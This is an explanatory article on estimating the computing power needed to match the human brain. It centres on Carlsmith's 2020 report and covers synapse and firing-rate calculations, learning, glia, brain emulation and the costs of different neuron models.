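# Estimating the computing power needed for human-level intelligence from the brain

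## What does it mean to match the brain's computing power?

The human brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence, and people have long used it to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to be as intelligent. The mathematician John von Neumann made such a calculation in a book published in 1958, after his death. Later, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power and plotted the growth in computers' power to forecast the year when computers would match the brain.

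In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) collected more than twenty estimates of the brain's computing power. They range from about 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ units of computation per second, though not all use the same units. The estimates differ partly because researchers know little about how the brain processes information, and partly because the people making them were answering different questions.

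### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It has a main body, branches called dendrites that typically receive signals from other cells, and a long tail called the axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

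The axon branches at its far end, and the branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses, where a thin gap separates the two cells. When a spike arrives, calcium enters the end of the axon and can trigger the release of chemicals (neurotransmitters) that drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the other side. The receptors cause ion channels to open, which shifts the receiving neuron's voltage towards or away from its threshold. Modellers often reduce this chemistry to a single number, the synaptic weight, which is the expected size and direction of the voltage change that one spike through that synapse causes in the receiving neuron. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides, and neuroscientists think the lasting changes underlie learning and memory.

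This standard picture is incomplete. Neurons also release chemicals that spread more widely and affect whole groups of cells, and some neurons exchange electrical signals directly through channels that join them. Some of the brain's non-neuronal cells, which are roughly as numerous as its neurons, may also help process information.

Many estimates of the brain's computing power multiply together basic counts of its parts. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 86 billion neurons, with some 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Synapses are harder to count. Estimates for the whole brain range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, or roughly 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron. The firmest figure, 164 trillion plus or minus 17%, covers only the neocortex. Any estimate based on the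 number of synapses in the whole brain is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, even before making assumptions about what a synapse does.

### What FLOP/s measures and what it leaves out

Computers store many numbers in floating-point form, as a set of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). When Carlsmith wrote, a V100, a processor widely used for AI, performed up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost around $1 billion.

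The working assumption is that a computer with enough FLOP/s could, by some method, turn the same inputs into outputs as good as the brain's, even if the brain does nothing resembling floating-point arithmetic. A minority of philosophers and scientists reject this assumption, and Carlsmith adopts it without defending it.

FLOP/s is still a narrow measure, because even a fast processor sits idle if it cannot store the numbers it needs or fetch them in time. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every time step. The gap between processing speed and memory has grown since. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has improved about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the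 links between chips. They now regard memory and those links, more than raw processing, as the main hardware obstacle to simulating a mammal's brain. Carlsmith's figures assume that memory and bandwidth are adequate and that little is lost to overheads, so a computer that meets one of his FLOP/s figures might still be unable to perform the brain's tasks.

A FLOP/s figure also leaves out the software. Even a fast computer needs the right program to do anything useful, and the figure doesn't measure how hard that program would be to find. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and made separate arguments that the software would be developed.

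### Four questions that sound alike

Carlsmith separates the questions with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You know of only one such bridge, an old one made of steel. It has no bricks to count, but you can try to work out how many bricks would do what that amount of steel does. If the work goes well, you might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough.

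A computer matches the brain's computing power if it performs enough FLOP/s that, given the right software, it could do any cognitive task a human brain can. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, about as well as an average reviewer. The deadlines are essential to the definition because FLOP/s is a rate, and a slower machine with enough memory could do the same calculations given more time. The definition excludes consciousness and personal identity, except insofar as they affect what the system does.

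We can't determine the minimum computing power needed for human-level intelligence from the brain's computing power alone, just as we can't determine the least steel a bridge needs from one old bridge, whose builders may have used far more than necessary. For some tasks, the minimum is far below what the brain has available. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster than nearly anyone, using a minute fraction of the computing power in any of these estimates. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some other tasks, the brain's methods are close to the greatest possible efficiency and also use most of its resources. If he is right, we could learn a good deal about the minimum from the brain, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Without something like it, evidence from the brain supports the claim that an amount is enough much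 better than the claim that anything less would fail.

Then there is the amount "equivalent" to a brain, which is how people most often put the question. How many bricks is a steel bridge equivalent to? There is no answer until someone says which property of the bridge they care about. Carlsmith finds four things that people might mean by the phrase:

- the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks in any way at all, which comes close to asking for the minimum
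- the power needed to perform them in a way that resembles the brain's own, where someone has to decide how close a resemblance counts
- the power needed by a system that realistic training or engineering could actually produce
- some analogy with the way people rate ordinary computers, which he thinks either collapses into one of the first two or raises fresh questions

A sentence such as "the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s" could mean any of these. Carlsmith looks only for budgets that are big enough, not for a unique equivalent.

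The last question is how much computation it takes to produce the system. In machine learning, developers train a program by running it an enormous number of times and adjusting it. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, while training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself during training. A system that takes a lot of compute to run also takes a lot to train, because training runs it many times, but an estimate of run-time compute is not enough to estimate training compute. The older forecasts, which compared the speed of a brain with the speed of a computer, dealt only with run-time compute.

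### Doing the brain's work and copying the brain

Whole-brain emulation is a different project, and its computing requirements often appear next to the ones above as if they measured the same thing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish this from simulation, and a footnote of theirs makes the distinction exact. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes according to a rule f, given an input I, and that produces an output through a function g:

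x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if, when started from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same series of inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if it also produces those outputs in the same way, meaning that F is the same as f apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, even the definition of simulation is too strict, because a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, and a tiny difference in starting state makes two chaotic systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

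Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if someone asks it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The language model fails if the goal is to preserve that particular person, but it may be enough if the goal is a system that writes as well as the diarist did. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* quotes a remark that large language models are, in a sense, "brain simulators", since they reproduce some human behaviour with a different architecture.

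Matching the brain's task performance is a weaker demand than emulating the brain, so it should need less computing power, but it requires more understanding of how the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that emulating a brain doesn't require understanding why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. A complete record of the parts and the local rules by which they change would be enough. Someone who wants only the brain's abilities can hope to discard most of that record, but has to know or guess which parts are unnecessary.

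Sandberg and Bostrom's FLOP/s figures for emulating a human brain show how much the level of detail matters. The figures below are those Carlsmith quotes from their table, plus the electrophysiology figure from *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

| Level of detail | What the model follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
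| Spiking network | individual neurons, their spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | ion channels, currents and voltages within cells | 10²² |
| Metabolome | also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | the random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

The figures are rough even by the standards of this subject. Carlsmith doubts the one for spiking networks because the method that seems to lie behind the rest of the table, with 10¹⁵ entities each needing 10 FLOP per update and updating a thousand times a second, would give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated in 2018 that a real-time molecular simulation would need about 4×10²⁹ FLOP/s, about thirteen orders of magnitude below the last row, so "molecular" evidently covers very different models. When Sandberg and Bostrom held an informal poll at a workshop on brain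 emulation in Oxford in 2007, the consensus appeared to be that the necessary level lay between the spiking network and the metabolome. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million, and the workshop's attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

Zanichelli and colleagues redid part of the calculation in 2025. (They cite the 2008 range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, presumably leaving out the single-molecule level.) They counted the operations needed for two kinds of model and multiplied by the numbers of neurons and synapses. The simpler model uses point neurons, which add up all their inputs in one place and fire when the total passes a threshold. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments, models the ion channels in each, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. For a mouse, they estimate about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes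 of memory. A single modern processor is fast enough for that but has too little memory. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but Colossus would be large enough. The company xAI built it from 100,000 processors, and its theoretical peak is above 10²⁰ FLOP/s at reduced numerical precision.

These totals assume that the computer updates every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically ten thousand times a second. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives would reduce the computing power needed by several orders of magnitude while simulating the same biology. But the totals could also be too low, because both models omit slower chemical signals, non-neuronal cells and long-term changes in synapses. Without those synaptic changes, an emulation could not form new memories. For these reasons, Zanichelli and colleagues do not present even the five-compartment version as an upper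 bound.

### Carlsmith's study

Carlsmith asked the first of the four questions, how much computing power is enough. He wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was estimating how much computing power it might take to train such systems, and she was to use his figures. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

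He considers four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling processes in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work machines can already do and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's energy use and the minimum energy physically required for computation to set an upper limit. The communication method, which he treats only briefly, uses the amount of information the brain moves between its parts. He gives the mechanistic method the most weight.

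Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's task performance, if the right program existed. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These probabilities express his personal confidence, and they leave room for a substantial chance that the requirement falls in the six orders of magnitude between the two figures.

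The first figure equals the peak speed of only ten V100 processors, which cost about $100,000 in total at 2020 prices. Carlsmith warned that this did not mean AI systems as capable as the brain would arrive soon, since someone would still have to create them. He also thought the way he found his experts had probably biased the sample towards people sympathetic to low estimates, and he reported no consensus on the question among neuroscientists or anyone else.

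## What does counting synapses and spikes give?

Von Neumann's calculation started from neurons. He supposed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells takes in about 14 distinct impressions per second, which gives roughly 10¹¹ bits per second for the whole nervous system. Later authors mostly counted synapses instead, because each neuron has thousands of them and each synapse can have a different weight. Their calculation is the simplest form of the mechanistic method:

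FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike at a synapse

Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of times per second that a spike arrives at a synapse, across the whole brain. The third factor is the amount of computation needed to work out what each arrival does to the receiving neuron.

Carlsmith takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The lowest and highest combinations are:

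10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The two results differ by a factor of 10,000. Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for a factor of ten, and uncertainty about the firing rate for another ten. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from uncertainty about how much computation a spike requires, which nobody can determine from anatomy. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, which is halfway between the two results on a logarithmic scale.

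This estimate covers only signals crossing synapses. Carlsmith allows a similar range for computing whether a neuron fires in response to its inputs. A full estimate must also include learning and the brain's other kinds of signals.

### The cost of one spike

A single FLOP might be enough to reproduce a spike's effect because, on the standard picture, a program can do this by adding the synaptic weight to a running total of the receiving neuron's voltage.

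Artificial neural networks use two operations at the corresponding point, because they multiply the sending unit's activity by the weight and then add the result. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so it needs no multiplication. People often compare an artificial unit's activity to a firing rate. A neuron has to send several spikes to convey a rate, so on that comparison each spike accounts for less than two FLOP.

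The addition can also be imprecise. Computers commonly use 32 or 16 bits for a floating-point number, but a synapse seems to store far less. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Carlsmith found other estimates as low as a quarter of a bit, and some experiments suggest that certain synapses have only two strengths. The receiving neuron's voltage probably carries 6 or 7 bits, because noise hides finer differences. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough.

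Real synapses are unreliable, which the simple addition does not account for. The chance that a spike triggers neurotransmitter release at a given site varies from below 10% to above 90%. A model could imitate this by drawing a random number for each spike, which takes little computation if the probabilities are simple. Most network models leave the randomness out. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, thought it was an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in some more complicated way.

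In a book published in 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP, rather than one, for computing the receiving cell's response to each spike. The current that a spike sets off in that cell rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Sarpeshkar treats this as a second-order filter, a process that turns a sharp pulse into a smooth rise and fall. The shape of the current matters when several spikes arrive close together, because the neuron may reach its threshold only if their effects overlap. The 40 FLOP could come from two operations for each of twenty one-millisecond steps, but Carlsmith was not sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind.

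Sarpeshkar counts about 40 FLOP per spike for the rise and fall of the synaptic current, at least one for applying the weight and ten for learning, which makes about 50. With 240 trillion synapses and 5 spikes per second, he gets about 6×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which he regards as a lower bound. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise the current's rise and fall with little computation or omit it. Carlsmith chose his upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave room for anything he had missed.

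### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, and researchers have driven one fast-firing type in slices of human cortex to an average of 338. But neurons in living brains usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10.

Even those averages may be too high, because electrodes detect neurons by their spikes and easily miss quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* puts the bias at about a factor of ten.

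Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, avoided the problem by working out how many spikes the cortex has the energy for. After each spike, the cell has to pump ions back across its membrane, and the pumps run on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. If we know how much energy the cortex spends on spikes, and how much one spike costs, the average rate follows:

average firing rate = energy spent on spikes per second ÷ (number of neurons × energy per spike)

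According to AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), brain scans show that the cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, and each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP. That gives the whole cortex an energy supply of roughly 3.4×10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute. To estimate how much energy a spike uses, Lennie scaled up an existing analysis of rat neurons to account for human neurons being larger and having more synapses.

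Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose every uncertain value to lower the estimated energy per spike, the average rose only to 0.94. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith's upper figure of 1 spike per second rests mainly on this argument.

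Lennie's calculation covers only the cortex, which contains less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith applies the result to the whole brain, although some cells elsewhere fire rapidly, including the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. The formula also multiplies the average firing rate by the average number of synapses per neuron, which is correct only if the two are uncorrelated. Martins and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2012 by treating different regions and types of neuron separately. They estimated that about 4×10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses per second, four times the top of Carlsmith's range.

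If the true average were 10 spikes per second, Carlsmith's high case would rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But the energy limit could also lower that estimate. Receiving signals uses energy too, so the brain may not be able to sustain both 10¹⁵ synapses and a spike per second at each.

### Why agreement among the older estimates means little

Older estimates often assumed much higher firing rates. The table shows seven that Carlsmith quotes, two by Kurzweil and one each by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the chip designer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark.

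| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Charge per spike | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ |
| Mead 1990 | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ |
| Freitas 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1 bit, with 64 bits to an operation | 10¹² |
| Bostrom 1998 | 5×10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits, counted as operations | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 calculation | 2×10¹⁶ |
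| Kurzweil 2005 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 calculations | 10¹⁹ |
| Tegmark 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10¹⁵ |

These estimates are loosely rounded, and Mead seems to have made a mistake, since his figures multiply to 10¹⁷. Kurzweil's 2005 figure is an upper bound for simulating a particular personality, and he allowed a thousand calculations per spike to cover interactions between inputs in the dendrites. At one spike per second, his calculation would give 10¹⁷.

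Most of the remaining spread comes from the assumed number of synapses, which varies by a factor of a thousand, and the assumed firing rate, which varies by a factor of 200. Merkle, Mead, Tegmark and Kurzweil in 1999 all did the same calculation, so they would have reached the same answer if they had used the same two values. Several published estimates near 10¹⁶ therefore provide little more support than one would. If modeling a spike at a synapse takes 10,000 operations, all four estimates are wrong for the same reason.

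High firing rates still appear in recent work. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, propose that neurons work in small spherical groups that store information in repeating patterns of spikes. In one of their two estimates of the brain's computing power, they treat each spike as the sum of the neuron's inputs. Adding up N numbers takes N − 1 additions, so their formula is:

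FLOP/s = number of neurons × (synapses per neuron − 1) × firing rate

The maximum they obtain is 1.72×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Spread over 86 billion neurons, that is 20 million additions per neuron per second. With 5,000 synapses per neuron, the number they assume when estimating the brain's storage, every neuron would have to fire 4,000 times a second. With 12,000, the top of the usual range, it would still have to fire nearly 1,700 times a second. In their own simulations, a neuron cannot fire again for 0.61 milliseconds after a spike, which limits it to about 1,600 spikes per second. Neurons in the networks they describe averaged between 76 and about 340 spikes per second when activity continued. At one spike per second and 5,000 synapses per neuron, their formula gives 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range.

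Ma and Guo get a still higher maximum, 6.24×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, by working out how much stored information the brain could operate on each second. To estimate the storage, they assume that the timing of neural activity can carry information down to the Planck time, about 5×10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which they consider the shortest physically possible interval. A spike lasts about 10⁴⁰ times longer. They acknowledge that nobody knows the limit for real neurons and suggest that it lies between attoseconds and picoseconds.

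### Charging for every millisecond

The basic formula charges only when a spike arrives. A synapse that receives one spike per second is idle for most of that second, and if its weight isn't changing, there is nothing to compute in the meantime. Simulations that update every synapse at fixed intervals, as in Zanichelli and colleagues' calculation, do the work anyway. With steps of one millisecond, the count is:

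10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second

At one FLOP per update, the total already equals or exceeds Carlsmith's high case, and shorter time steps raise it further. Updating at every step probably accounts for much of the gap between Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation figures and the estimates based on counting synapses.

A simulation can instead update synapses only when spikes arrive. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described one in 2009 that did this, while updating its neurons at every step. They still estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so skipping idle synapses does not guarantee a low total.

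Conventional AI hardware also performs many calculations for idle connections. Multiplying by zero takes as long as any other multiplication, and the chip company Cerebras has reported that between half and nearly all of the numbers in typical deep-learning calculations are zeros. Carlsmith treats this as an engineering problem and leaves it out of his estimate, along with other overheads, so a machine that cannot skip the zeros would need a much higher peak speed than he gives.

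The model also determines whether a program can skip the idle time. A current that fades follows a known curve, so the program can calculate its value when the next spike arrives. If a synapse contains several chemicals that keep interacting between spikes, there may be no such shortcut. Learning may involve this kind of chemistry.

### What learning adds

The estimate so far assumes fixed synaptic weights. But the human brain can learn new tasks, so an estimate of the computing power needed to match its performance has to include learning.

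Some of the changes are so rare that they hardly affect the total. Adult humans grow at most a few hundred new neurons a day, by the estimates Carlsmith favours. In adult mice, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses form, disappear or appear over two weeks. If 5% of human synapses turned over every two weeks, using a million FLOP to model each change would add only about 4% to the computation needed for transmission, assuming one spike per second and one FLOP per spike.

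Changes to the strength of existing synapses are harder to dismiss. Some last for only hundreds of milliseconds. Others depend on precise timing. For example, a synapse may strengthen if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaken if it fires just after. A model of such a synapse has to track every spike, even if lasting changes are rare.

No theory of how the brain learns has general support, so Carlsmith looked at how much computation known learning rules need. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse changes according to activity in the neurons on either side of it, sometimes together with a reward signal. Each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, works backwards through a network to find how each weight contributed to an error. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, so learning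 roughly doubles the total. Three of the neuroscientists he consulted favoured estimates of about this size.

More elaborate learning rules can require more computation. In a model proposed by Benna and Fusi in 2016, each synapse has several hidden variables that change at different speeds, which helps the network store new memories without immediately overwriting old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. When Kaplanis and colleagues built a version with 30 extra variables per synapse in 2018, their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error, require far more computation as a network grows, but Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses them.

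Carlsmith's best guess is that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike is enough for learning as well, which would keep the total between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also argues from Lennie's estimate that more than half of the cortex's energy is used to maintain neurons' resting voltages, produce spikes, and restore the ions that spikes displace. Less than half remains for everything else, which might suggest that learning takes no more computation than ordinary signalling. This is weak evidence, because a process that uses very little energy in a cell can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

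Survey evidence of this kind probably leans towards low figures. Carlsmith notes that researchers may neglect some models because they take too much computing power to run, and the same would apply to learning rules. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses, as well as the synapses themselves. The effect of learning also depends on the figure it multiplies. Doubling 10¹³ FLOP/s matters little, but updating every synapse every millisecond would take at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith lists learning among the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method, but adds that failing to rule out a high requirement is no reason to make it the best guess.

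### Chemicals, glia and direct electrical contact

The brain's other signals may be essential to what it does and still take little computing power to model. For example, a hormone level could change the behaviour of a billion neurons, and a program could store it as one number. Carlsmith argues that signals tend to need little computation when they are slow, rare, or spread over many cells, and that each of the brain's other signals has at least one of these features or has no clear role in the brain's tasks.

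Neuropeptides, which are larger molecules that neurons release into the space between cells, fit the argument well. A given nerve ending can take about 400 spikes to release one packet, and neurons that make oxytocin each release about one packet every few seconds. The molecules can last for minutes and act on cells hundreds of micrometres away. They usually work through receptors whose effects begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes.

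Suppose a program tracks diffuse chemicals by dividing the brain's 1.2 litres into cubes a tenth of a millimetre across and following a hundred chemicals in each. If it updates every chemical ten times a second, with ten operations each time, it needs roughly 10¹³ FLOP/s. Letting every neuron respond separately to every chemical at the same pace, with one operation per response, adds nearly 10¹⁴. The total is about a thousandth of Carlsmith's high case of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but about ten times his low case of 10¹³. His argument is therefore much stronger evidence that diffuse chemicals won't push the requirement above his range than that the bottom of the range is enough.

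Slow processes can still require a lot of computation, because a cell can run many of them at once. The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla has suggested that each neuron performs about a million chemical computations per second. Across 86 billion neurons that comes to nearly 10¹⁷ per second, although a chemical computation is not a FLOP. Carlsmith keeps this kind of computation out of his estimate by counting only what affects the signals a cell sends to others. Eve Marder, another neuroscientist he consulted, warned that the usual division between fast and slow processes comes partly from the limits of experiments and models, and that the two interact in real brains.

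Glia are the most disputed case. They include astrocytes, star-shaped cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. In 2019, Mu and colleagues reported that astrocytes in zebrafish add up evidence that the animal's current actions are failing and then trigger a change in behaviour. This computation is important to the fish, but keeping a running total and using it to switch behaviour takes very little arithmetic.

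Carlsmith gives two reasons for expecting glia to add little to the computing power needed. First, the brain contains about as many glial cells as neurons, so if each took as much computing power to model as a neuron, the total would at most double. Second, one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because astrocytes may have more connections than neurons. According to one paper, each human astrocyte influences about two million synapses. The brain has far too few synapses for that number to be typical if each synapse belongs to one astrocyte. But if astrocytes make up 20–40% of glia and divide all the brain's synapses among themselves, each would still have between 3,000 and 60,000.

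How fast astrocytes respond matters more. Researchers once thought astrocytes responded only over seconds and as whole cells. Later experiments found responses about 120 milliseconds after neural activity, and others found local responses to single events at a synapse. If astrocytes adjust individual synapses at that speed, their signals are neither very slow nor diffuse. The extra computation would still depend on the number of spikes as long as spikes trigger the responses, so a few more FLOP per spike might be enough. But a model that recalculated each astrocyte's effect on every synapse ten times a second would need at least 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

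Carlsmith's evidence on glia and neuropeptides ends in 2020. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy could support and uses 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for one brain. Sharma says that counting spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and that adding dendrites, neuromodulators and glia raises the figure by orders of magnitude. But the range comes from earlier literature, and Sharma does not separately calculate the computation needed for glia or chemical signals, so the claim adds little to the case against Carlsmith. A stronger case would need evidence that astrocytes or peptides control large numbers of synapses individually and quickly while a brain performs its tasks.

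Electric fields probably matter less. Active neurons create fields that slightly change the voltage of their neighbours. Chiang and colleagues showed in 2019 that a wave of activity could cross a cut between two pieces of hippocampus, where neither chemical nor direct electrical contacts could have carried it. Researchers typically measure voltage changes below 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs about 15 millivolts to reach its threshold, and nobody has established that these changes serve a function in a healthy brain. Because a field acts on groups of cells, a model might need only a coarse summary of it. Otherwise, the model would have to divide the space between cells into small elements and calculate the field in each, which could take a lot of computing power.

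The argument from slowness and imprecision fails for gap junctions, the channels that join some neurons directly. They pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, between particular cells, in both directions, and they transmit small changes in voltage as well as spikes. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, suggested treating a gap junction as a synapse that updates at every time step. At a thousand steps per second, one gap junction would then need as much computation as a thousand chemical synapses that each receive one spike per second. With 10¹⁴ chemical synapses, slightly more than one gap junction per neuron would double the computation needed for transmission. Gap junctions are much rarer than chemical synapses, but Carlsmith gives no count of them for the human brain. He guesses that they add little, mainly because he has the impression that neuroscientists consider their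 role minor.

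## How much computation does one neuron do?

After adding up the effects of arriving spikes, a program must still compute whether the receiving neuron fires, a step Carlsmith calls the firing decision. This step might seem to need almost no computing power by comparison, since a neuron has thousands of synapses and only one output. Barak Pearlmutter, one of Carlsmith's experts, expected the amount of computation to be "in the noise".

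The synapse estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s counts computation only when a spike arrives at a synapse, but a program may have to check the neuron much more often than each synapse receives a spike. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses and each receives one spike per second. At one FLOP per spike, the synapses need 1,000 FLOP per second. If the program checks every millisecond whether the neuron has reached its threshold, it also makes 1,000 checks per second. These checks double the total if each takes one FLOP, and they need 13 times as much computing power as the synapses if each takes 13 FLOP.

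There may be ways to check less often whether a neuron should fire. Christiano suggested collecting the inputs over many time-steps and calculating all the output spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar appears to count the computation for the firing decision only when the neuron fires, at 1,200 FLOP each time. With his average of 5 spikes per second, that is 6,000 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 1.2 million FLOP/s for running the same model continuously. The program would still need some less computationally demanding way to determine when to run the model. Recalculating only when an input arrives doesn't help much, because the neuron in the example receives an input every millisecond on average.

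### From a simple threshold to a whole cell

The computation each check requires depends on the neuron model, and neuroscientists use models of very different complexity. The simplest comes from artificial neural networks. It adds up its inputs and applies a function called a ReLU, which passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The ReLU takes about one FLOP.

An integrate-and-fire model also tracks the neuron's voltage over time. The voltage rises with each input, leaks back towards its resting level, and resets after a spike. In a 2004 comparison of neuron models, Izhikevich estimated that this model takes roughly 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond to simulate, but he advised against using it because it can't reproduce some basic behaviour. The most common excitatory neurons in the cortex, for example, fire quickly when a steady input begins and then slow down. His own model has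 two equations and only one nonlinear term, the square of the voltage. He claims that it reproduces the behaviours he lists using 13 FLOP per millisecond.

The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron includes equations for the cell's ion channels. Its single-compartment form assumes that the voltage is the same throughout the cell. Izhikevich estimated that advancing this model by a tenth of a millisecond takes 120 FLOP.

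The largest models include the dendrites. In 2011, Hay and colleagues published a model of a large cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex, which divides the branches into many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to imitate this model. Carlsmith's costs for the different models, rounded, are:

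| Neuron model | FLOP per time-step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit (ReLU) | 1 per 10 ms | 10² | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 per 1 ms | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network imitating a layer 5 cell | 2×10⁷ per 1 ms | 2×10¹⁰ | 2×10²¹ |
| Detailed biophysical model of that cell | perhaps 10¹⁰ per 1 ms | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

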